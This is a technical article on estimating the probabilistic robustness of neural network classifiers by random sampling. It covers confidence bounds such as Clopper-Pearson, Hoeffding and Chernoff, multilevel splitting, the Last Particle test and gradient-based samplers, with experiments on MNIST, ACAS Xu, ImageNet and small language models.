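# Estimating the probabilistic robustness of neural network classifiers by sampling

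## Failure probability and what random samples can establish

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and returns one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the input, some too slight for a person to notice, can change the label. Researchers call a classifier's resistance to such changes its robustness, and they measure it in two ways. Adversarial robustness requires that no change within an allowed range alters the label, while probabilistic robustness requires only that random changes from a stated distribution rarely alter it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) covers formal verification, which proves that a network withstands attacks up to a certain size, statistical verification, which estimates probabilities, and benchmark tests on images with blur, noise or similar corruption.

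The statistical approach makes many randomly altered copies of one input, runs the classifier on each, and counts the copies on which the label changes. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what can be concluded from the count, particularly when it is zero.

### One image, one distribution

Take a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Write x for one such image, a 3, and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. The classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score. Now let every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, move up or down by a random amount of at most 0.1, with all amounts equally likely and each pixel independent of the rest. This rule is the perturbation distribution, D. It spreads probability evenly over a box in 784 dimensions centred on x.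 The failure probability p is the share of that probability which falls on images with a different label:

p = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x)) = ∫ 1[f(x′) ≠ f(x)] dD(x′)

Here x′ is a random draw from D, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed this integral as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they call D the "input model". They define failure using a margin function, which is the highest score among the other nine digits minus the score of the original label. A draw fails when the margin is zero or more.

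Many papers report the complement, 1 − p. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the probability that x′ and x receive the same label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, instead compares the label of x′ with the true label. The difference matters when the classifier mislabels the original image. Suppose it labels the 3 as an 8, and every perturbed copy as an 8 too. Then p is 0 by Zhao's definition and 1 by the benchmark's. The integral above follows Zhao, so a low p means that the prediction is stable, not necessarily that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, gives the same warning about certification. Also, p belongs to one image, and an average over many images is a different, global quantity.

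### Existence, frequency and threshold

A single image in the box with a changed label is enough to show that an adversarial example exists, however unlikely a random draw is to land on it. Zhao lists two closely related questions: how far the box can grow before it contains an adversarial example, and which point in it gives the highest prediction loss. All three questions concern the worst point. The probability p measures how common failures are by volume. Deciding whether p lies below some tolerance θ often takes fewer draws than estimating p accurately.

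Distance to the nearest adversarial example and the failure probability p can rank two classifiers differently. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), which calls p the adversarial density, illustrates this with two classifiers around the same input. Classifier A's nearest adversarial example is farther away than classifier B's, but A mislabels most of the region beyond that distance. Classifier B mislabels some points close to the input and few elsewhere, so it has the lower p despite doing worse on distance.

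A draw that changes the label proves that an adversarial example exists, but many draws without a change don't prove that there are none. If the network's scores vary continuously, any adversarial example where a wrong label scores clearly higher than the correct one has neighbours with the same wrong label. The failure probability p is then above zero, but it may be too small for any sampler to detect in practice. For example, a box half as wide as the original in each of 784 directions has only 2^−784 of its volume, or about 10^−236.

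Webb and colleagues give two reasons to care about p. First, a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a classifier with one obscure failure from one that fails on half of all draws, and a large network that recognises objects in the path of a car will almost certainly have a failure somewhere. Second, most applications accept some level of risk, so it is enough to show that p is small. Both reasons depend on perturbations arising by chance. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an attacker targets the weakest point instead of drawing at random.

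Sampling cannot decide whether p ≤ θ without some risk of error, so Baluta and colleagues add two parameters to the task. The error probability δ is the chance, over the random draws, that the procedure returns a wrong answer. The margin η is the width of a band just above θ in which either answer is acceptable. A sound test returns Yes with probability at least 1 − δ when p ≤ θ, and No with probability at least 1 − δ when p > θ + η. The band is needed because no finite number of draws can reliably distinguish p = θ from a p only slightly above θ.

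### Deterministic certification

Deterministic certification addresses the existence question by trying to prove, from the network's weights, that no point in the box changes the label. If the method is sound, a certificate guarantees this. A sound method may be incomplete, so a failure to certify does not imply that the input is vulnerable (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). Fast certifiers over-approximate the network, for instance by bound propagation or convex relaxation (*Robust Privacy*, 2026). Layer by layer, they compute a set that contains every value the layer could produce and usually some that it could not. An exact certifier does not over-approximate, but its task is computationally hard. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs either zero or its own input. Once the units that output zero are fixed, the network is a linear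 function that a linear program can search quickly, but n units allow up to 2^n such patterns. A network can also encode a logical formula so that an input with the forbidden output exists only if the formula has a solution. The general question of whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output is therefore NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains hard for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. In practice, exact verification needs access to the weights and is typically limited to smaller models (Zargarbashi et al., 2026).

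Computing exactly how common failures are is also hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, the counting analogue of NP-complete, using a translation from logical formulas that preserves the number of solutions. Random sampling avoids this difficulty by estimating the proportion of violations instead of computing it exactly. It also needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read the resulting labels.

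### No failures in N draws

If we draw N perturbed copies of the 3 independently from D, each has probability p of receiving a label other than f(x). The number of these failures, K, therefore follows a binomial distribution, whatever the network's architecture. Baluta and colleagues list independence of the draws as the only assumption their method needs.

Suppose that K = 0. A classifier with failure probability p produces such a clean run with probability (1 − p)^N. Choose the number u that makes (1 − u)^N equal to δ, and announce "p ≤ u" after a clean run. If p is in truth larger than u, a clean run had a probability below δ, so the false announcement happens with probability below δ. Solving for u gives

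u = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N

With δ = 0.01 the logarithm is about 4.605, and 4,603 draws without a failure give p ≤ 0.001. Statisticians call the version with δ = 0.05 the rule of three, since ln 20 is close to 3. The number of draws depends much more on the bound than on δ. A bound ten times lower requires about ten times as many draws, 46,050 for p ≤ 0.0001, whereas lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million only triples the number, from 4,603 to 13,809. *CC-Cert* (2021) gives 10,000 as the minimum number of draws for a bound of 0.0001, but a classifier with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in that many draws.

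The rule limits the risk of certifying a bad classifier, but not the risk of failing to certify a good one. If p is 0.0005, half the bound, a run of 4,603 draws contains no failures only about 10% of the time. Even at p = 0.0001, the figure is only 63%. A test that meets both requirements on a sound test, with θ = 0.0005, η = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, has to tolerate some failures. It needs roughly 63,000 draws and returns Yes if at most 45 of them are failures. Much of the later work on sampling methods aims to use fewer draws when p is far from the threshold.

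### Some failures in N draws

The same reasoning extends to any count. After k failures, discard every value of p so large that k or fewer failures would have had a probability below δ. The upper bound u is the value at the edge:

P(K ≤ k, if p = u) = δ

This is the one-sided form of the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Software computes u as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, which reduces to the zero-failure rule when k = 0. The bound is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. Because K takes only whole-number values, the actual error rate is usually somewhat below δ.

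Suppose 3 of 10,000 perturbed copies of the digit change the label. The observed rate is 0.0003, and the exact upper bound at δ = 0.01 is about 0.001004. This is just above 0.001, so an analyst who had fixed θ = 0.001 in advance could not claim p ≤ θ.

The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, treats the observed rate as normally distributed around p. For the same data it gives an upper bound of about 0.0007, which is lower but too often wrong. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, class it and other methods based on the central limit theorem as unsound, because for some values of p their intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. This is a particular problem when failures are rare. After zero failures the Wald interval contains only p = 0, yet a classifier with p = 0.0001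 would produce zero failures in 37% of runs of 10,000 draws. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. Current papers on certification still use it, including *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies it to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for matching images), and the work of Zargarbashi and colleagues.

### Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds

Exact bounds need numerical inversion, which is trivial for a computer but awkward inside a proof. Theorists therefore often use inequalities with a closed form. Hoeffding's and Chernoff's both follow from a single device. Let q be a rate below p. For any s > 0, the event K ≤ Nq is the same as the event exp(−sK) ≥ exp(−sNq). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level by its mean divided by that level, and independence turns the mean of exp(−sK) into a product of N equal factors. Hence

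P(K ≤ Nq) ≤ [(1 − p + p·exp(−s))·exp(sq)]^N

The best choice of s yields Chernoff's bound, exp(−N·d(q, p)), with

d(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The function d is the relative entropy, a measure of how easily data tell two coins apart. At q = 0 Chernoff's bound becomes (1 − p)^N, so it reproduces the zero-failure rule with nothing lost. Hoeffding's bound comes from replacing d(q, p) by a smaller and simpler quantity, 2(p − q)²:

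P(p − K/N ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to add to the observed failure rate. A margin of 0.001 at δ = 0.01 requires an N of about 2.3 million. Budde and colleagues, who credit the binomial case to Okamoto in 1959, use the two-sided form, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) and would raise N to about 2.65 million. After 3 failures in 10,000 draws, the one-sided margin at the same δ is 0.0152, so the upper bound on p is 0.0155, about fifteen times the exact bound.

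A second simplification of Chernoff's bound, which Baluta and colleagues use as a lemma, keeps p in the exponent. It states that the probability that the observed rate is at least t below p is at most exp(−Nt²/(2p)). At p = 0.001, that exponent is 250 times as large as Hoeffding's. The table gives the upper bounds on p from each inequality at δ = 0.01.

| Method | 0 failures in 4,603 draws | 3 failures in 10,000 draws |
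|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Chernoff, simplified | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0224 | 0.0155 |

The gap comes from variance. A single draw has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Hoeffding's margin does not depend on p, so it must be wide enough for p = 0.5, where the failure count fluctuates far more than it does when failures are rare. With an observed rate of one half in 10,000 draws, the two methods nearly agree, with margins of 0.0152 for Hoeffding and 0.0117 for the exact bound. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) addresses the problem by taking the better of a Chernoff bound and Massart's inequality, another closed-form bound that is tighter when the observed rate is close to 0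 or 1.

A sample size derived from a Chernoff bound can be larger than one derived from Hoeffding's bound. Baluta and colleagues describe a direct estimation strategy that takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² draws and answers Yes if the observed rate is at most θ + η/2. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that means over 55 million draws, which they estimate would take more than 1,083 hours of GPU time for a large image network. Hoeffding's one-sided bound with the same half-margin of 0.0005 would require about 9.2 million. The constant 12 arises because the formula has to cover every possible p up to 1, which discards the term that makes Chernoff's bound tight for small p.

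Statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities in simulated systems, has gone through the same correction. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that its algorithms used Hoeffding's inequality almost by default. In their experiments, better intervals and knowledge of the system's structure together cut the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude. Hoeffding-type bounds have a short proof and extend easily to quantities other than counts, but there is little reason to use them for a plain count of rare failures with N fixed in advance.

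### What δ refers to

The classifier and the image are fixed, so p is fixed too, and the only randomness is in which perturbed copies the sampler draws. Budde and colleagues explain the guarantee by imagining the entire procedure repeated many times with fresh draws. With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value of p. *Double Down on Defense* likewise states its guarantee as a probability "over the certification samples".

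The claim "p ≤ 0.001 with δ = 0.01" contains two different probabilities. The bound on p means that at most one perturbation in a thousand changes the label, and δ means that the method behind the claim is wrong in at most one run in a hundred. The claim does not mean that the classifier is 99% robust or, strictly, that p is below 0.001 with probability 99%, since p is a constant and such a statement needs a prior distribution over its possible values. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die of unknown bias. If one face fails to appear in five throws, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 bounds its probability by 0.55. The face may still be more likely than that, but then the probability of not seeing it in five throws was below 0.1.

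The guarantee at level δ holds only if the analyst follows the procedure it was derived for. Rerunning the test with new random seeds until a run finds no failures breaks it. Less obviously, Budde and colleagues show that stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough is also unsound with ordinary intervals, so methods that stop early, such as *PRoA* (2022), need inequalities that allow for it. An analyst who tests 100 digits at δ = 0.01 each may expect up to one false bound among them. Testing each image at δ = 0.0001 makes all 100 bounds hold together with probability at least 99%, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This only doubles the draws per image, from 4,603 to 9,206, because the number of draws grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

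### Distribution and dimension

None of the formulas depends on the number of pixels. Each perturbed image yields one bit, recording whether the classification changed, and K has a binomial distribution whether the image has 784 values or the 150,528 of a 224 by 224 colour photograph. In both cases 4,603 draws without a change support p ≤ 0.001, although each draw takes more computation on a larger network. Exact certification does not share this advantage, because it searches over the network's activation patterns.

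Dimension does affect p itself, because it changes where the sampling distribution concentrates. In the MNIST box, the chance that all 784 pixels move by less than 99% of the allowed 0.1 is 0.99^784, or about 0.0004, so almost every uniform draw moves at least one pixel by nearly the maximum. If we instead draw a size r uniformly between 0 and 0.1, then move each pixel uniformly within ±r, half of all draws keep every pixel within 0.05. An artificial classifier that failed exactly when some pixel moved by more than 0.099 would have p above 0.999 under the first distribution and below 0.01 under the second, even though the allowed range, and therefore the answer to the existence question, is the same for both.

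A bound on p therefore applies in deployment only to the extent that D resembles the perturbations that occur there, and drawing more samples from D cannot test that resemblance. Independent uniform noise on every pixel is easy to sample, but it poorly describes the effects of a smudged scan or a tilted camera, where neighbouring pixels change together.

The number of draws needed grows as failures become rarer. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p draws, which is 100,000 at p = 0.001 and 100 million at p = 10^−6. The zero-failure rule requires fewer draws, but it still needs about 4.6 billion without a failure to establish p ≤ 10^−9 at δ = 0.01. Webb and colleagues consider failures in verification problems typically too rare for direct sampling to be feasible, and they used a method that reaches rare failures in stages.

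## Multilevel splitting for very rare failures

Multilevel splitting uses information that a plain count of failures discards, namely how close each draw came to changing the label. It starts with ordinary random draws, keeps the ones closest to failing, generates new points from them and repeats. The product of the fractions kept at each stage estimates p. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951 as a way to estimate particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version to neural networks. Related methods are called importance splitting and, in reliability engineering, subset simulation.

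### Rising levels

The margin function that defines failure also measures how close a draw is to failing. Write it s(x) and call it the failure score. A draw fails when s(x) reaches zero. Now take a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_J, the last of which is 0. A point that reaches one level has also reached every lower one, so p splits into a product:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{J−1})

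This holds exactly for any choice of levels. If the levels lie close together, every factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample, however small p is.

The adaptive version chooses the levels during the run. It draws N perturbed copies of the image from D, ranks them by failure score, and sets L₁ to the score that a chosen fraction ρ of them reach. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, L₁ is the 1,000th highest score and the first factor is 0.1. The 1,000 survivors are a fair sample of the region above L₁, but repeating the cut on survivors alone would leave a single copy after four levels, so the algorithm refills the population by drawing 10,000 times from the survivors at random with replacement.

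The refilled population consists mostly of duplicates, which add no new information until they separate, so the algorithm applies M Metropolis-Hastings moves to each copy. Each move proposes a small random shift and accepts or rejects it by a rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. When D is uniform over a box and shifts in opposite directions are equally likely, the algorithm accepts a shift if the new point lies in the box and its failure score is still at least L₁. Otherwise the copy stays where it is. Webb and colleagues tune the length of the shifts so that the algorithm accepts roughly 23% of them for each copy.

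After the moves, the algorithm ranks the population again, sets L₂, and continues. Once at least a fraction ρ of the copies are misclassified, it sets the level to 0 and uses the misclassified fraction as the last factor. A successful run therefore also produces examples of the failure it measures.

If no failure exists, the levels keep rising but never reach 0. Webb and colleagues therefore add a floor, P_min. The running product can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the algorithm stops and returns zero.

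### A failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷

Suppose p = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and ρ = 0.1. Six full levels bring the product down to 10⁻⁶, and at the seventh about 30% of the copies are failures, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each refill takes ten million forward passes, one for every proposed move. The estimate needs six refills, or about 60 million passes. The published algorithm runs a seventh refill to refresh the failures it returns.

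A fair comparison with plain sampling must be made at equal accuracy. The product's error depends mainly on the errors of its factors, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes for the same kind of estimate in communication networks. If the copies at each level were independent, a factor P would contribute about (1 − P)/(N·P) to the squared relative error. Six factors of 0.1 and one of 0.3 would then give a standard error of 7.5% of p. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 590 million draws for the same accuracy, roughly ten times as many passes as splitting. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

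| p | Full levels | Passes with splitting | Standard error, ideal case | Plain draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 20 million | 4.5% | 160,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 40 million | 6.2% | 8.7 million |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 | 60 million | 7.5% | 590 million |
| 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 | 90 million | 9.1% | 400 billion |

Splitting is wasteful for common failures. Its advantage grows as failures get rarer, because a thousandfold drop in p adds three levels to a splitting run but multiplies the plain sampler's work by a thousand. The copies can run in parallel, but the moves and the levels have to run one after another.

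This assumes that M moves are enough to make the duplicates behave like independent draws. In theory, the estimate is unbiased if sampling at each level is perfect and the failure score has a continuous distribution, but real chains of moves only approximate perfect sampling.

### The collision-detection test

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that classified pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. With the settings of the example above, splitting found a violation for each of the 172, while plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property missed 8. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

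Both methods also returned zero for all 328 properties without violations, but this doesn't test either method, because there were no violations to find. The useful evidence comes from the 8 rare cases, where plain sampling found no failures in 10¹⁰ draws but splitting did. By the zero-failure rule, p in each of these cases is below about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at δ = 0.01. For the more common violations, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

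On the same network, raising ρ to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rarer events and made them depend heavily on the number of moves. At ρ = 0.1, the number of moves had little effect, and changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Harder problems may be more sensitive to these settings. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), from reliability engineering, warns that too few samples per level can make subset simulation substantially inaccurate.

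### Image classifiers

Webb and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added uniform noise to ten test images from each dataset and varied ε, the largest change allowed to a pixel. The estimated p fell smoothly as ε shrank. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, and their estimates needed more moves, up to 2,000. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty minutes for each plain estimate with 5 billion draws.

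They then tested a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network with about 2 million parameters, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Memory limited the population to 300 copies. Each splitting estimate took five to fifteen minutes, and the results agreed with those from plain sampling, which took about an hour to make 5 million draws.

This agreement covers only part of the range. Five million draws measure p to within 10% only down to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and five billion only down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below those values, there was no independent estimate of that precision to compare the curves with. The error bars from 30 repeated runs are narrow, but the runs would also agree with one another if they all missed the same failures.

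### Bracketing the share of robust images

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a training method that can also certify robustness. It builds a convex set containing every output the network could produce under the allowed perturbations of an image, and trains the network to reduce the loss at the worst point in that set. If the worst point still has the correct label, the image is certified as robust to those perturbations.

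Webb and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST normally for 100 epochs and then with this method for 100 more, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50. During training, they ran splitting on 50 test images at three noise levels. The network was already robust to ε = 0.1 on most of the images before the robust training began. That training improved robustness at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs. Certification could not have detected this decline because the certifier ran out of GPU memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.1, it could not run before epoch 32.

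Where both methods ran, they bounded the share of robust images from opposite sides. The certifier is incomplete and misses some robust images, so its count is a lower bound. Splitting returns zero for every robust image, because there are no failures to find, but it may also return zero for some vulnerable images, so its count of zeros is an upper bound. This upper bound holds however badly the chains explore the box, because missing a failure can only raise the count.

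Webb and colleagues point out that users can tighten the upper limit by lowering P_min but cannot control how loose the convex set is. They set P_min to exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels to reach at ρ = 0.1. Yet this is not especially small in 784 dimensions, where a box 72% as wide in every direction contains less than exp(−250) of the original volume. Failures could fill that smaller box and still be counted as having zero probability. Lowering P_min also doesn't help if the copies cannot reach the failures.

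### When splitting returns zero

An input whose label changes proves that failures exist, whether it comes from a splitting run or from plain sampling. A splitting run that returns zero proves much less. Webb and colleagues correctly note that if the algorithm had continued until it produced a positive estimate, that estimate would have been below P_min, but this doesn't show how close the estimate would be to the true probability p.

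For example, a box may have two separate regions of raised failure scores. The larger one has near misses but no failures. One random draw in 100,000 lands in the smaller one, and failures fill 1% of its volume, so p = 10⁻⁷. A run with N = 10,000 has a 90% chance of starting with no copy in the smaller region. In that case, if the moves are too short to cross between the regions, the levels rise through the larger region, the product falls below P_min, and the run returns zero, whether P_min is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Plain sampling with 100 million draws would find ten failures on average.

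An unbiased estimator can still return zero in nine runs out of ten, if the remaining runs return values high enough to compensate. An analyst who makes three runs will probably see three zeros and be reassured by their agreement.

Only the first stage, where the draws are independent, gives a bound that holds without assumptions about the moves. If none of 10,000 initial draws fails, the zero-failure rule gives p ≤ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.01. Any lower figure depends on how well the chains explored. In work on testing autonomous vehicles, Arief, Cen and colleagues likewise warn that rarity can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), on the reliability of engineered systems, notes that a local approximation may describe the failure region incompletely.

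### The Last Particle test

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) addresses the missing guarantee by testing whether p lies below a threshold θ, rather than estimating p accurately. At each step, its algorithm, Last Particle, finds the copy with the lowest failure score, makes that score the new level, and replaces the copy with a fresh draw from the region above that level. If even the lowest copy has changed its label, the algorithm stops without certifying. If this has not happened after m steps, it certifies that p is below θ.

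The benefit of removing single copies is that the number of steps follows a known distribution. Suppose that the N copies are independent draws from the region above the current level. The share of that region which lies above the lowest copy is then distributed like the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. Its negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1/N. The logarithm of the remaining probability therefore falls by independent exponential steps, and the number of steps it takes to pass ln p has a Poisson distribution:

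steps before reaching failure ~ Poisson(N·ln(1/p))

Neither the network nor the dimension of the image appears in this distribution, just as neither appears in the binomial distribution for the number of failures in plain sampling. We can limit the risk of a false certificate to δ by choosing m so that a Poisson variable with mean N·ln(1/θ) reaches m with probability at most δ. If p is larger than θ, the mean is smaller and the risk is lower.

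With N = 2, θ = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.01, the mean is 46 and m is 64. Each replacement copies a surviving point and applies t random moves to it. With a typical t of 50, the maximum is about 3,200 forward passes, compared with 46 billion for the zero-failure rule. Tit and colleagues estimate that their method is four orders of magnitude more efficient than Webb and colleagues' method, assuming the latter uses N and M of about 1,000 each.

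The two methods do not perform equally well, however. By the Poisson formula, a test with a population of N = 2 certifies 99% of the time only when p is below about 10⁻¹⁸, eight orders of magnitude under the threshold. With N = 20, p only needs to be below about 10⁻¹², but the maximum number of steps rises to 512. N = 2 is even worse for estimating p. The estimate halves at every step, so if p is 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run takes 46 steps and gives 2⁻⁴⁶, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate is still unbiased, because an occasional short run gives a far larger value. A network with no failures always passes, whatever N is.

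The guarantee is non-asymptotic in that it holds for any number of copies, even two. It still requires each replacement to be an independent draw from the region above the level, and Tit and colleagues prove this only in the limit of many moves. They show that the distribution of the levels converges exponentially fast as t grows, provided the density of the proposed moves never falls below some positive minimum. Their proposition does not give the value of t needed for a particular network. In the two-region example, a population of two would nearly always start outside the small region, and a few dozen short moves would never find it. The test would then certify with the same confidence as if no failures existed.

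### Certificates from a population of two

Experiments with the Last Particle test suggest this is a practical concern. Tit and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and checked five properties of each. They set θ to 10⁻⁵⁰, N to 2 and t to 40, and compared the results with a complete verifier from the ERAN toolkit. The test certified all 107 cases the verifier proved. It also certified 9 of the 112 cases the verifier rejected, and it gave the same answers in ten repeated runs. The test reached a decision in the 6 cases where the verifier did not.

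Tit and colleagues attribute the 9 errors to a threshold that was not low enough, which would mean that the failure regions occupy less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume. But these networks have only five inputs, so a cube of that volume would have sides 10⁻¹⁰ as long as those of the input box, too small for single-precision arithmetic to resolve. The counterexamples may lie on a boundary that has no volume. It seems at least as likely that the two particles never reached a larger failure region, and ten identical runs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

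On MNIST, they compared the test with DeepPoly, another incomplete certifier. The results again bound the share of robust inputs from below and above, this time for four networks with θ = 10⁻³⁵.

| Largest pixel change ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The test took about one second per image, while DeepPoly took between six and nine. At ε = 0.1, the two methods together left 63% of the images undecided. Either DeepPoly's approximation is too loose to prove these images robust, or they have failures that random moves did not find.

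The test also ran on networks far too large for exact verification. It was applied to ResNet50 on 100 ImageNet images, with θ = 10⁻¹⁵ and t = 20. At ε = 0.02, it averaged 1,537 forward passes and 34 seconds per image, and certified 81% of the images. At ε = 0.06, it averaged 1,160 passes, because more runs found a failure and stopped early, and it certified 59%.

### Following the gradient

Random moves explore a space of many thousands of dimensions slowly, and both groups suggested using gradients to speed this up. A network's gradient shows which small changes to an image raise the failure score fastest, and computing it by backpropagation takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) built a sampler based on this gradient in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. Reliability engineers had already combined subset simulation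 with gradient-based moves, according to *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023).

Gradient moves need a smooth target, which a hard level does not provide because it accepts every point above it and none below. The 2023 method instead gives each point x the weight exp(−βV(x)), where V(x) is the amount by which the failure score falls short of zero, so V = 0 for every failure. At β = 0, all points count equally and the population follows D. As β grows, points far from failure lose their weight, until only failures remain. The average weight under D therefore falls from 1 to p, and the algorithm estimates this fall as a product of ratios, one for each increase in β. Between increases, it discards low-weight points, duplicates others, and then moves them all. A Langevin move takes one step along the gradient and adds random noise. A Hamiltonian move gives the point momentum and follows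 its path for several steps. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects the errors that finite steps introduce in both kinds of move.

On an MNIST image with ε = 0.15, where p was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' method gave estimates that were far too low when it made few moves per level. Its average estimate was close to p with 500 or more moves, whereas the Hamiltonian version needed about ten and its estimates varied much less. To isolate the effect of the gradient, Tit and colleagues also ran their own algorithm with random moves instead of gradient moves. With few moves, this version also gave low estimates. The simpler Langevin moves did slightly better than the Hamiltonian ones. When p was near 10⁻⁷, the differences were smaller, but the gradient versions' estimates still varied less.

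The most serious result was for a ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph with ε = 0.01. The gradient methods estimated p at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, while Webb and colleagues' algorithm returned zero even when Tit and colleagues used larger populations and more moves. At that value of p, plain sampling would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure in about 420 million draws, so the zero came from poor exploration, as in the two-region example.

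These comparisons lack an independent ground truth because the reference values come from long runs of the Hamiltonian method, one of the methods being compared. On MNIST, however, every method approached those values as the number of moves and copies increased. A linear model allowed a cleaner check because its p is known exactly. At p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods had a modest advantage that disappeared with enough forward passes, while at p = 10⁻¹² they were clearly better across the full range of forward passes.

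The method needs access to gradients, so it does not work on a black box or on models such as random forests. The user also has to tune how quickly β rises for each architecture. Like Webb and colleagues, Tit and colleagues show only that the estimate is unbiased and converges as the population grows, and they leave error bounds for finite samples to future work. Gradients also do not solve the problem of isolated regions, because they point uphill from wherever the copies already are.

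Adversarial attacks, which search directly for misclassified inputs, can also guide the sampling. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use an attack to locate a vulnerable region, sample heavily there, and reweight the samples to estimate the probability of failure under D. The method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Tit and Furon acknowledge that it depends on the attack's success and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

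### Splitting inside language models

The most recent successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), applies splitting to language models. Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability that, over random input texts, a given token receives the highest score as the next word. Choosing the next token is classification with 48,262 labels, and their failure score is again a margin, the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, so they run the splitting on the network's last internal activations, with Langevin moves.

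They tested it on three transformers of one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated the true probabilities by counting how often each token appeared over 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so their reference probabilities are noisy. Methods that searched the input text often found no input that produced the token and returned zero. Splitting was closer to the truth on average than the strongest earlier method, which recombines pieces of observed activations and tends to overestimate. But splitting's errors varied more from token to token, and the earlier method scored better under a loss that heavily penalizes underestimates.

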